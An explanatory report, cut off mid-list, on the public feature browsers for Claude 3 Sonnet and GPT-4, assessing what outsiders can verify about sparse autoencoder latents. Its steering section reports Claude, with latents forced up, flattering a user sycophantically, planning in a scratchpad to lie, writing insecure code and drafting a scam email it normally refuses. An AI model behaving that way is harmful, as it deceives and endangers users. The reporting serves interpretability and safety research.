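# Public Feature Browsers for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4: What Outsiders Can Check

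## Feature browsers and the claims they might support

A feature browser is a public website that lets people look inside a language model one small unit at a time. Anthropic put one up for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and OpenAI put one up for GPT-4 in June. Both companies otherwise keep these models private. Each page covers a single unit and lists texts on which it is active. The units are part of a second, much simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, which researchers at each company trained to rewrite the model's internal activity in terms that people might be able to read.

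A visitor sees a number, a label and some text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), the paper behind the Claude pages, includes an entry numbered 1M/3 and labelled "Transit infrastructure". "1M" stands for an autoencoder with about a million units, and 3 is the unit's place in it. Below the label are snippets, cut off mid-word, about train lines that all have to cross the same bridge, the underwater tunnel between Oakland and San Francisco, and an aqueduct on the way to Wrexham. The shading behind the words runs from white, where the unit is inactive, to orange, where it is most active.

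Most people who read that entry will agree with the label. But the snippets support only a small part of what readers could easily conclude from them: that Claude has a detector for transport links, that the detector responds to all of them, and that Claude relies on it when writing about trains.

### From tokens to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, which is the model's internal activity at that point. The numbers depend on the preceding text as well as the token, so "bridge" produces different lists in a traffic report and in a description of a song.

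A model's activity is hard to interpret one neuron (one computing unit of the model) at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a tiny model with 512 neurons and found one that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Their leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This can work because only a few concepts are present at any moment.

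A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. Anthropic calls its units "features", a word that researchers also use for whatever concepts the model really has inside. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, call them latents, which avoids the confusion. The autoencoder approximates the model's activity at a token as a weighted sum:

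$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activity, a list of $D$ numbers, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is the approximation to it. $F$ is the number of latents. $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction of latent $i$, another list of $D$ numbers, which stays fixed once training ends. $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant list that the autoencoder adds every time. The remaining term, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$, is the activation of latent $i$: how strongly the latent responds at this token. The autoencoder computes it as

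$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

where $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a list of $D$ weights, $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a single number that works as a threshold, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero.

Training balances a penalty on the gap between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ against a penalty on total activation. The second penalty drives most latents to zero on most tokens. In each of Anthropic's three autoencoders, the largest of which has about 34 million latents, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. OpenAI's version replaces the second penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

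A made-up case with two numbers of activity and three latents shows the arithmetic. Suppose the token is "pont" in a French sentence about a bridge, and the model's activity there is $\mathbf{x} = (3, 1)$. Latent 1 (bridges) has direction $(1, 0)$, latent 2 (French) has $(0, 1)$, and latent 3 (cooking) has $(-0.6, -0.8)$. Let the encoder weights equal the directions, let every threshold be $-0.5$, and let the constant be $(0.2, 0.3)$. Then:

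- $f_1 = \text{ReLU}(3 - 0.5) = 2.5$
- $f_2 = \text{ReLU}(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$
- $f_3 = \text{ReLU}(-1.8 - 0.8 - 0.5) = \text{ReLU}(-3.1) = 0$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = (0.2, 0.3) + 2.5\,(1, 0) + 0.5\,(0, 1) + 0\,(-0.6, -0.8) = (2.7, 0.8)$$

The approximation differs from the true activity by $(0.3, 0.2)$. In a browser, the page for the bridge latent could show this sentence with "pont" in strong orange, and the page for the French latent could show it in a faint tint. There would be no reason to include it on the page for the cooking latent. A visitor sees the shading, but the company keeps the activity, the weights and the thresholds, so the visitor can't check the 2.5 or work out what "puente" would have given.

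### Six kinds of claim

People make at least six different claims on the strength of pages like these.

| Claim | What it asserts | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | At least one latent is readable | One honest example |
| Specificity | When this latent is active, the concept is usually there | Random activations of this latent |
| Sensitivity | When the concept is there, this latent is usually active | New inputs, put through the model and the autoencoder |
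| Readable share | Most latents are readable | Random latents |
| Completeness | The latents cover what the model represents | The whole set, plus an independent list to hold it against |
| Causation | The latent changes what the model does | The running model, with the latent forced up or down |

The claim that a readable latent exists needs the least evidence. One example is enough, provided the texts shown are what the search returned and nobody removed the awkward ones. Templeton and colleagues make only this claim about their first four showcase latents, and they test separately whether most latents are readable.

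Even so, a readable latent is weaker evidence about the model than it looks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, while holding some of the autoencoder's weights at or near random starting values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated interpretability (a language model explains latents, and a test checks how well the explanations fit), against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had earlier run the opposite control, training an ordinary autoencoder on a model whose weights they had shuffled. They got many latents for single tokens and could make little sense of the others. One possible explanation for both results is that the readable structure comes from the trained model's activity, and an autoencoder can pick up some of it without finding the units the model works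 with.

The best worked example of specificity is a latent for Arabic script in Bricken and colleagues' tiny model. A computer can easily identify the script, so they could count its tokens. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, roughly a 600-fold enrichment. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5.

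Because of that spread, specificity has to be measured on random activations, that is, texts drawn at random from all those on which the latent is active at all. The top activating examples come entirely from the 98% end. Sampling from activation buckets (bands of strength, with some examples from each) is much better, but it still isn't a random draw. Suppose a latent has 900 weak activations, 25% of them on topic, and 100 strong ones, 98% on topic. Its true specificity is about 32%, but pooling equal numbers from the two bands gives about 62%. Buckets show how the meaning shifts with strength, but the reader has to know how many activations fall in each to get a single overall figure.

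Abstract concepts can't be checked by counting characters in a script, so Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations per latent on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). Strong activations scored well, and weak ones scored lower. For example, the transit latent is weakly active on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts, which is either a generalisation or a mistake. People also find weak activations harder to interpret. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested themselves on 56 latents from a very small model. For each test, they read five texts, four of which activated a latent at similar strength, and tried to spot the intruder. They found it 65% of the time overall and 78% of the time at the strongest activations,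 compared with 20% for guessing.

Sensitivity, conversely, is how reliably a latent activates when its concept is present. No collection of activating texts can establish it, because such a collection by definition excludes the texts on which the latent failed to activate. The Arabic latent stays inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent is active instead. Bricken and colleagues could see this because they had the model and could look at Arabic text on which their latent was off. Templeton and colleagues say they had more difficulty measuring sensitivity in Claude.

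A later study, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025), offers a workable test. Tian and colleagues showed a language model 15 activating texts for a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and ran the new texts through Gemma 2 2B and its public autoencoder. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Blinded judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate their latent "indistinguishable" from the originals, against 83% for real activating texts, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures. The 82 latents are only 6% of those tested, but Tian and colleagues had already filtered out about four-fifths of their initial sample, mostly latents too rare or too dependent on long context to test. They also found that average sensitivity falls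 as autoencoders get wider, and the widest they tried had a million latents, compared with 16 million in GPT-4's.

Gao and colleagues use "precision" for what this report calls sensitivity and "recall" for what it calls specificity, the reverse of the usual statistical pairing. They grade the explanation as a predictor of the latent, whereas the definitions above grade the latent as a detector of the concept. For example, they mention a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" has good recall because it covers all of the unit's activations, but poor precision because it also covers many cases where the unit is silent. Under the definitions above, the same unit is a specific but insensitive detector of "stop".

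### Random latents and random activations

Readers can learn about a single latent from random activations, which are different texts for that latent, and about the autoencoder as a whole from random latents, which are drawn from all of it.

Estimating what share of latents are specific requires a random sample of latents and a random sample of activations for each. If a company publishes 500 random activations of its most striking latent and all of them are on topic, that is good evidence that this latent is specific. It says little about the millions of others, because the sample contains only one latent and the company hand-picked it. If the company instead draws 500 latents at random and publishes the strongest text for each, a reader can estimate how many latents look sensible at their strongest activation, but can't tell whether any of them is specific.

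One of Bricken and colleagues' team graded 162 latents and neurons, a small sample, without knowing which was which. The grader used texts sampled evenly across the range of activation strengths. On a rubric where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. For Claude, Templeton and colleagues used automated scoring to compare 100 random latents from the million-latent autoencoder with 100 random neurons, and the latents did significantly better on average. This is a fair comparison, but beating neurons is a low bar and doesn't mean that most latents are readable.

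A random sample of 100 latents is enough to estimate roughly what share are readable, even when there are millions. If 80 of the 100 are readable, the true share is probably within about eight percentage points of 80%. The choice of whether to count dead latents can matter more than this sampling error. About 65% of the latents in Claude's 34-million-latent autoencoder were dead, meaning inactive over a test sample of ten million tokens, so "most latents are readable" could be true there only if it excludes the dead ones.

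Automated scoring uses "random" in yet another sense. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the scoring method of SAEBench, a widely used benchmark, in which a language model judges whether a latent is active in each of 14 short passages. Ten are random stretches of ordinary text, on which the latent will nearly always be inactive. A judge that answered "inactive" for all 14 would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.7 may reflect no understanding of the latent.

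### Completeness and causation

One good counterexample is enough to show that a set of latents is incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest autoencoder. They think they are quite likely orders of magnitude short of the full set. Showing that a set is complete is harder, because nobody has a list of what the model represents. A missing latent also doesn't prove that the information is missing, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify New York City.

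An autoencoder can reproduce activity well and still miss most of the directions in it. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare, with about 20 active at a time. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth, OpenAI's design, which keeps only the $k$ largest activations, recovered 43%. The Claude autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance. Artificial data may be easier or harder to decompose than a real model's activity, but explained variance alone can't show how complete a set of features is.

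A page of snippets provides the weakest support for claims about causation. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent could respond reliably to something without affecting what the model writes. They test for an effect by steering, which means forcing a latent to a chosen value while the model runs. One of their latents is active on bugs in code. When they forced it to three times its observed maximum on code with no bug, Claude produced an error message. When they forced it to a strongly negative value on code that did have a bug, Claude gave the output that the correct code would have produced.

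If steering a latent changes the output, that is good evidence that the latent can affect behaviour, but weaker evidence about what it does on ordinary text, since steering typically needed values outside the range seen in real text. Setting a latent to zero and observing the output is closer to normal conditions, and those results cast doubt on treating strong activation as a sign of importance. On a question about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal affected the answer most.

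### Partial disclosure

Partial disclosure means publishing the outputs of an analysis without the model, the autoencoder or the means to rerun the analysis. For GPT-2 small, an old and public model, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI released code and a full suite of autoencoders, so anyone can enter a new sentence and see how the latents respond. For GPT-4, they released only a viewer. Anthropic released no autoencoder for Claude either, and Templeton and colleagues cite safety and competition as reasons for withholding even the model's size and the units on some plots.

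Under this arrangement, outsiders can check some of the six claims better than others. They can read a page and judge whether a latent makes sense. They can also count how many of the published activations fit the label, though they have to trust the company that these were sampled at random. They can't test sensitivity or causation, because both require putting something new into the system. For example, a visitor can't find out whether 1M/3 is active on "the ferry is late again".

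## The Claude 3 Sonnet browser

Anthropic put the Claude pages online on May 21, 2024, in the web version of the paper by Templeton and colleagues. The team studied Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model, in the same version that customers were using at the time. Clicking a latent's identifier in the web paper opens its page, and an interactive map places latents with similar directions close together. The team posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026.

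Anthropic did not release the model, the autoencoders or the text that it trained them on. Templeton and colleagues also used a simplified version of the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, for the same safety and competition reasons they give for withholding Sonnet's size. They don't explain the simplification, so the shading on a page may fall on slightly different pieces of text from those the model processed. This hardly matters for judging whether a snippet is about trains, but it would matter to someone working out which fragment of a word activates a latent.

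### Three autoencoders at one depth

Each layer of Claude adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. All three of Anthropic's autoencoders read this stream halfway through the model. The team chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the alternative, the activity of the neurons inside a layer, and so takes less compute to work with. A model may also spread a single concept over several layers, and the residual stream adds up the pieces. The team also expected the middle of the model to hold the most abstract concepts. The browser therefore covers only one depth of Claude, and concepts that later layers help to represent are still, in the team's words, "impossible to properly interpret".

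| Autoencoder | Latents | Dead | Living, approximately | Identified in the text of the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 56 |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 6 |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 83 |

The largest autoencoder has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Each of the three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity. The latents don't capture the rest, which is up to 35%, so no page in the browser can show anything about it.

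### What a visitor can open

The last column of the table gives the number of different identifiers in the paper's text, about 145, or roughly one for every 100,000 living latents. This is only a rough guide to the size of the browser, because Templeton and colleagues don't say how many pages it has, and the map includes latents that the text never mentions. For the tiny model of 2023, by contrast, Bricken and colleagues put a link labelled "Browse All Features" at the top of their paper.

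Anthropic's researchers chose the latents they discuss. They had too many to inspect them all, so they searched for interesting ones, mostly by giving Claude a prompt on a subject and looking at which latents were most active. This often turned up latents for punctuation or particular words, so they also used sets of prompts and kept the latents that were active on every relevant prompt and inactive on the others. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts, for instance by asking it for examples of "AIs pretending to be good". They found more latents by looking at the neighbours of those they had already found, or by estimating which latents most affected Claude's next word. To find a latent that is active on insecure code (1M/570621), they trained a simple classifier to tell secure programs from vulnerable ones and looked at which latents it relied on.

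All of these methods favour latents that respond to something a person can name. The team also used labels from automated interpretability to see quickly what a latent was for, so a latent with a vague or wrong label would have been easier to overlook. Templeton and colleagues say that they picked their four showcase latents for their straightforward interpretations, and that these are "not intended to be a representative example" of the rest.

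The largest group of identifiers is in an appendix that lists 90 latents that might matter for safety, 22 from the 1M autoencoder and 68 from the 34M one. The latents fall into eleven categories, including deception, biological weapons and the dangers of AI. Claude wrote most of the short descriptions, and people wrote the rest.

Because the identifiers are fixed, a reader can compare the paper's labels for the same latent in different places. In the main text, 34M/29589962 is labelled "Treacherous turns", an AI safety term for the moment when an AI that has been pretending to behave well becomes strong enough to stop. None of the snippets involves such an AI. They are about a company that changes its behaviour once a deal is complete, a platform that brings in advertising once it is dominant, and a prosecutor who goes back on a promise. The appendix describes the same latent as "People exposing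 their true goals after a triggering event", which fits the snippets better. Another latent, 34M/25499719, is "Developing biological weapons" in the main text and "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the appendix. The main-text label sounds much more alarming than the appendix description, which fits a latent that would be expected in a model that can follow a news story about bioterrorism.

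Identifiers also allow limited comparisons between autoencoders. In *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a researcher from another team that trains sparse autoencoders took the appendix's 22 latents from the 1M autoencoder and looked for counterparts among those it lists from the 34M one. Seven had a match and 15 did not, which the researcher took as evidence that autoencoders don't find a consistent set of latents. But both lists were hand-picked, so the result mostly reflects which latents Anthropic chose to include. A latent for nuclear enrichment, for example, could easily exist among the larger autoencoder's 12 million living latents without being listed. One commenter on the post was 80% confident of finding at least some of the missing counterparts with access to Anthropic's full map, but said this was impossible without the company's help.

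The public map shows the neighbourhoods of selected latents. Templeton and colleagues measured closeness by the angle between two latents' directions, then flattened the result into two dimensions for display. An immunology latent, for example, has one nearby cluster on weakened immune systems, another on colds and flu, and a third on vaccines and laboratory techniques. A group on legal immunity is further away. The map also shows concepts splitting into more latents in larger autoencoders. A single San Francisco latent in the 1M autoencoder corresponds to two in the 4M and eleven in the 34M. A group of earthquake latents in the two larger autoencoders has no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

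A visitor can see that the labels in a neighbourhood are related, but cannot check that the latents are close together without their directions, which Anthropic did not release.

### How Anthropic gathered the examples

Templeton and colleagues filled the pages with examples from two public text collections, The Pile (without its "books3" part) and Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. For each latent, they gathered the top activating examples and random examples from buckets evenly spaced between zero and the latent's maximum activation. If the maximum were 10 and there were five buckets, the first would hold activations up to 2, the second those from 2 to 4, and so on.

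The browser contains random activations of a kind as well as top examples. The paper itself shows only top examples, usually about five snippets for each latent, which the team picked as representative of the top 20.

The draws within each bucket are random, so a visitor can estimate how often the label fits at each level of strength. To estimate how often it fits for the latent as a whole, the visitor would also need to know how many activations each bucket holds. As an easy fix, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests printing each bucket's share of all activations next to it. For the four showcase latents, the paper charts how often each strength occurs, so a reader can estimate the shares by eye.

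The choice of texts also limits what a page can show. Judging by the snippets, much of the material comes from film and television dialogue and from comments on a technology forum. The examples for "Sycophantic praise" (1M/847723) include a toast to Emperor Nero and a courtier addressing "your Czarness". The examples for "Biding time / hiding strength" are largely people plotting revenge. These examples illustrate flattery and patience in fiction well. The pages can't show whether the same latents are active when Claude flatters a user, or would be if it were hiding something, because neither public collection includes the conversations on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude. The autoencoders' training text didn't include them either. Templeton and colleagues warn that the examples may not clearly show what a latent does if it is specific to chat.

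The latent 1M/80091 activates especially reliably in conversations with Claude, and the team speculate that it plays an important part in Claude's assistant persona. Its public snippets are transcripts with an interviewer, a programme host, a secretary and a character in a game. The paper labels it "Dialogue speakers / assistants" beside those snippets and "AI Assistant" beside an experiment on Claude. The second label may well be right for chat, but a visitor couldn't have inferred it from the snippets.

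The images in the paper are weaker evidence than the texts because the team chose them by hand, mainly from Wikimedia Commons. A few good cases are enough to show that a latent learned from text alone can respond to a photograph of the same thing, which is a striking result. But hand-picked images can't show how often the latent also responds to photographs of something else. The researchers found a set of latents that were strongly active on many images regardless of content, and had to filter them out by comparing each image with an unrelated one, such as a picture of Taylor Swift.

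### Random latents and neurons

Anyone can confirm that readable latents exist by opening a few pages. The texts come from public collections, so a visitor can also look up a snippet's source to confirm that it is genuine and read the words around it, but still has to trust that the shading is accurate.

The paper's claims about typical latents are much harder to check. Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons by having Claude 3 Opus explain each unit from some of its activations, then use the explanation to predict the unit's activations on other text. They also had Opus grade random latents and neurons on the 0-to-3 scale, and they looked through 50 of each themselves. All three comparisons favoured the latents. The neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts.

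The team published charts of the scores but did not identify the 100 latents, which are probably the most useful thing missing from the browser. Anthropic identified about 145 latents that it had picked, so adding pages for 100 that it hadn't picked would not have been much more work, and the safety and competition reasons for withholding the model don't obviously apply to those pages. With them, outsiders could have read the same sample and estimated what share of latents make sense to a person, without relying on Opus's scores.

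Even then, the sample would cover only the smallest autoencoder, the 1M, where two in 100 random latents would be dead, compared with about 65 in 100 in the 34M. Most of the latents the paper identifies, including nearly all those about dangerous AI, come from the 34M, so a good average for the 1M is not evidence about the latents neighbouring these.

Templeton and colleagues also tested whether latents might be copies of single neurons, which would leave little reason to train an autoencoder. They took a random subset of latents from the 1M autoencoder and compared each one's activations with those of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They concluded that the vast majority of latents have no strongly correlated neuron.

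The researcher behind *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* found 0.3 surprisingly high, and simulated what unrelated neurons would produce. The best match in the simulation stayed below 0.02. A standard approximation agrees. If $M$ unrelated neurons are compared with a latent over $n$ tokens, the highest correlation that chance is likely to produce is about

$$r_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln M}{n}}$$

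For 240,000 neurons and 100,000 tokens, the numbers the researcher assumed, this gives 0.016. (The post's guesses about Claude's size really imply about 2.3 million neurons, but that only raises the result to 0.017.)

A correlation of 0.3 is far above chance but still weak. Its square is 0.09, so the neuron accounts for about 9% of the variation in the latent. A neuron can also respond reliably to the latent's concept and still have a low correlation with the latent. Suppose a neuron responds every time the concept appears, and equally to ten other concepts that are just as common. If both units are simply on or off, the correlation between them is about $\sqrt{1/11}$, or 0.3. This is the pattern we would expect from superposition. The 82% figure is therefore good evidence that most latents aren't copies of a single neuron, but not that they are unrelated to individual neurons. Templeton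 and colleagues also compared a random set of latents with their best-matching neurons and found almost no resemblance in meaning, which is further evidence that most latents aren't copies of single neurons.

The browser has no data on neurons, so readers can't check any of this there. The paper's text also doesn't break down the remaining 18% of latents, whose best matches could be anywhere from just above 0.3 to nearly 1.

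### London boroughs and rare concepts

Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for the London boroughs by giving Claude a phrase with each borough's name in it and noting the five latents most active on the final token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation singled out the borough. About 60% of the boroughs passed in the 34M autoencoder, or about 19 of the 32.

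The procedure could undercount or overcount the boroughs that have a latent. It looked only at the five most active latents, and relevant latents are sometimes much further down, so it may have missed some. For example, on the Kobe Bryant question, the latent for his team, the Lakers, was only the 70th most active, though it was among the five with the most effect on the answer. The standard for a match was also fairly generous. A latent for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would have narrowly qualified as a latent for Feynman.

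Visitors can't use the browser to check the claim about London boroughs. The team did not say which boroughs had a matching latent, and none of the labels in the paper's text names a borough. If the team had published the identifiers, visitors could have opened the 19 or so pages and checked whether each latent was really about a borough such as Bexley or Camden. They still couldn't have confirmed that the other boroughs had no latent, because that would require searching all the latents.

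How common a concept is helps predict whether an autoencoder of a given size will miss it. Templeton and colleagues ran the same kind of search on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each group, and checked the results against how often each name occurs in text similar to the training data. More common names were more likely to have a latent, and the chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of living latents. For the 34M autoencoder, with about 12 million living latents, that is somewhat less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with around a billion living latents.

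This rule also makes it less certain that the dead latents are really dead. A latent that activates on average once every 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not activating during the ten-million-token test ($e^{-10/12} \approx 0.43$). The chance is probably lower in practice, because real latents often respond to several tokens in a passage and to related subjects. But some of the 65% could be latents that activate only rarely, and these would represent the kind of obscure concept that people might want to look up.

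### Steering the safety-relevant latents

The claim with the widest interest is that latents for things like deception and insecure code change what Claude does. Steering starts by splitting the model's activity into two parts: the autoencoder's approximation and whatever the approximation misses. The researchers change one latent in the approximation, leave the remainder alone, and let the later layers run on the result. In the notation used earlier, forcing latent $i$ to a value $c$ changes the activity to

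$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \left(c - f_i(\mathbf{x})\right)\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

They do this at every token, expressing $c$ as a multiple of the highest activation seen in the autoencoder's training data. In the made-up case with the word "pont", the bridge latent had an activation of 2.5 and the model's activity was $(3, 1)$. If the latent's maximum were 4, setting it to five times that, or 20, would change the activity to $(20.5, 1)$. The team usually tried multiples between −10 and 10. Multiples around 100 typically made Claude produce nonsense, such as repeating one token forever. They suspect that steering needs values above the observed maximum because related latents normally act together and steering changes only one of them.

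The table gives a selection of the results, with details of the conversations from the arXiv version of Templeton and colleagues.

| Latent | Multiple of maximum | Situation | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe code, 1M/570621 | 5 | Writing a C program that copies a string | Reserved one byte too few and never freed the memory |
| Sycophantic praise, 1M/847723 | 5 | A user claims to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" | Called the user an "unmatched genius", where it normally corrects the claim |
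| Gender bias awareness, 34M/24442848 | 5 | Completing a sentence about a nurse | Used only female pronouns, where it normally offers both, and discussed the history of the profession |
| Secrecy or discreetness, 1M/268551 | 5 | Thinking out loud in a scratchpad | Planned to lie to the user |
| Internal conflicts and dilemmas, 1M/284095 | 2 | A user tells it to forget a word | Revealed the word and explained that it can't forget, where it normally claims to have done so |
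| Scam emails, 34M/15460472 | 10 | A request for an email asking someone for money | Wrote one asking for $1,000,000, where it normally refuses |
| Dialogue speakers / assistants, 1M/80091 | −2 | "Who are you?" | Described itself as "a person who is here to help you" |

Readers can check some of this, such as the bug in the steered C program. The program reserves only 13 bytes for "Hello, World!", which has 13 characters, but C needs one more byte to mark the end. To check whether the latent caused the bug, readers would need to run the model with and without the change. Ideally, they would also force up some unrelated latents by the same amount, to rule out that strongly forcing up any latent leads to careless code.

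The paper also contains no success rate. Each result is a single conversation, or a few, and the team chose which to print. They compared steering with latents to another method, using seven latents selected because steering with them had already worked. The other method takes the difference in Claude's activity between one or two examples with the concept and one or two without it, then pushes the model in that direction. It worked about as well for two of the seven and was not useful for the other five. This is some evidence that the latents add something when examples are scarce, but it doesn't show how many of the 90 latents in the appendix would do what their labels suggest.

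Templeton and colleagues discourage alarming interpretations of these results. Any large collection of human writing includes text about liars, flatterers and killer robots, so they aren't surprised that Claude, which was trained on one, has latents for them. They don't think the existence of these latents alone should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. When they set a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, Claude's output alternated between racist abuse and self-condemnation. They found this unnerving, but say it doesn't mean the model would produce such text in normal operation. They also say the paper doesn't show that any latent is useful for safety in practice.

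The team are also candid about their best example of latents at work in an ordinary answer, without steering. The question was about the capital of Kobe Bryant's state. The five latents whose removal most affected Claude's preference for Sacramento over Albany were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, which looks very much like a chain of reasoning. When the question was instead about his team's biggest rival, removing the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. The team call the first prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". When they replaced Albany with a different wrong answer, the same method sometimes found latents for trivia questions or for places in general. Other prompts gave no interesting intermediate steps, perhaps because the relevant work happens in layers that these autoencoders don't cover.

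Templeton and colleagues measured how active each latent was and how much removing it changed the answer, using the Kobe Bryant prompt and a second one about a man who wants to be alone. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.12. An estimate that accounted for how the later layers would respond had a correlation of 0.81 with the effect of removal, but computing it requires running the model.

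## The Golden Gate Bridge feature, checked from outside

Latent 34M/31164353, labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", probably has more public evidence behind it than any other latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, so it should be the one outsiders are best able to check. It has a page in the browser, and Anthropic published a chart of how well the label fits at different activation strengths. For one day in May 2024, anyone could also talk to a version of Claude with this latent forced to a high value.

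Templeton and colleagues print five of the snippets that most strongly activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature. One mentions a huge park next to the bridge, another comes from someone hoping to see it before sunset, and a third describes a different structure that people compare to the bridge because of its colour. All five contain the words "Golden Gate Bridge", so a reader can't tell from them whether the feature responds to the bridge or just to those three words.

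The team answered that with a test that requires access to the model. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, removed any English in brackets, and ran each sentence through Claude. On all six, this latent had a higher average activation than any other. The Greek sentence spells out the English name by sound, while the Russian and Vietnamese ones translate it, so the latent can't just be matching a spelling or a sound. The autoencoder has about 12 million living latents, so this result would be very hard to explain if the latent had nothing to do with the bridge.

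This is much weaker evidence about sensitivity, because the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is one of the easiest possible cases. The latent might still miss passing mentions, or descriptions that never give the name. Templeton and colleagues call the exercise a basic check, and say they found sensitivity hard to measure rigorously because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. A latent may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it would not activate on many texts chosen to fit the label. Tian and colleagues avoid this problem by generating texts from examples alone. When they added automated descriptions in early trials, the generated texts activated the latents less often.

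Robert Huben, who published *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* in the newsletter *From AI to ZI* and on the forum LessWrong, suggests a cruder test that would still be informative. He would search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot the latent's activation at each occurrence. Outsiders can run the search, since The Pile and Common Crawl are public, but only Anthropic can supply the activations. The plot should use the activation at the end of the phrase, because at "Golden" the model has not yet processed "Gate Bridge", so a lack of activation there wouldn't count against the latent.

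The shading shows some places where the latent fails to activate on words that fit its label, but only in texts that activate it somewhere. In *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Joel Burget (2024) used the shading to question a different latent, labelled "Rwanda", because the snippets show no activation on the word "Rwanda". That latent may respond to descriptions that follow the country's name, which would make the label slightly wrong.

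### Scoring a thousand activations

To measure specificity, the team had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activations of the latent against this rubric:

| Score | Relation between the label and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant to the whole passage, compared with ordinary internet text |
| 1 | Related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text near them |
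| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports checking a number of examples by hand and finding that Opus generally scored them correctly. The strong activations all fit the label well, and essentially all of the strongest were on references to the bridge. Scores fell as activations weakened. The weaker activations included those on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and monuments elsewhere.

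Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the decline, which can't be told apart from the scores alone. Activation strength may reflect how confident Claude is that the bridge is relevant, in which case a good detector should activate weakly on doubtful text. The label may be slightly off, and something like "landmarks, above all the Golden Gate Bridge" might fit more of the range. Or the autoencoder may have failed to separate this concept from others, or overlapping directions inside Claude may interfere with each other. In either case, some of the weak activations would be noise that no label could describe.

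The graded activations came from the autoencoder's training text, whereas the browser's examples come from the two public collections. A visitor who combines the chart with the page is therefore mixing two different samples. The samples may well be similar, but nobody outside Anthropic can check whether they are.

### Huben's estimate

Huben's post appeared on June 3, 2024, 13 days after the paper. It argues that naming a latent after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security", and that this latent is usually active on text that is irrelevant to the bridge. The evidence is the paper's own chart, which shows how often each activation strength occurs and which scores Opus gave at each strength. Huben gives an annotated copy of it and the conclusions, without spelling out the steps. They were probably something like this:

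1. Take all the activations above zero and find the median, the strength that half of them fall below.
2. Look up the score that Opus typically gave at that strength. Huben reads it as 0, or irrelevant.
3. Find the strength above which the label fits well.
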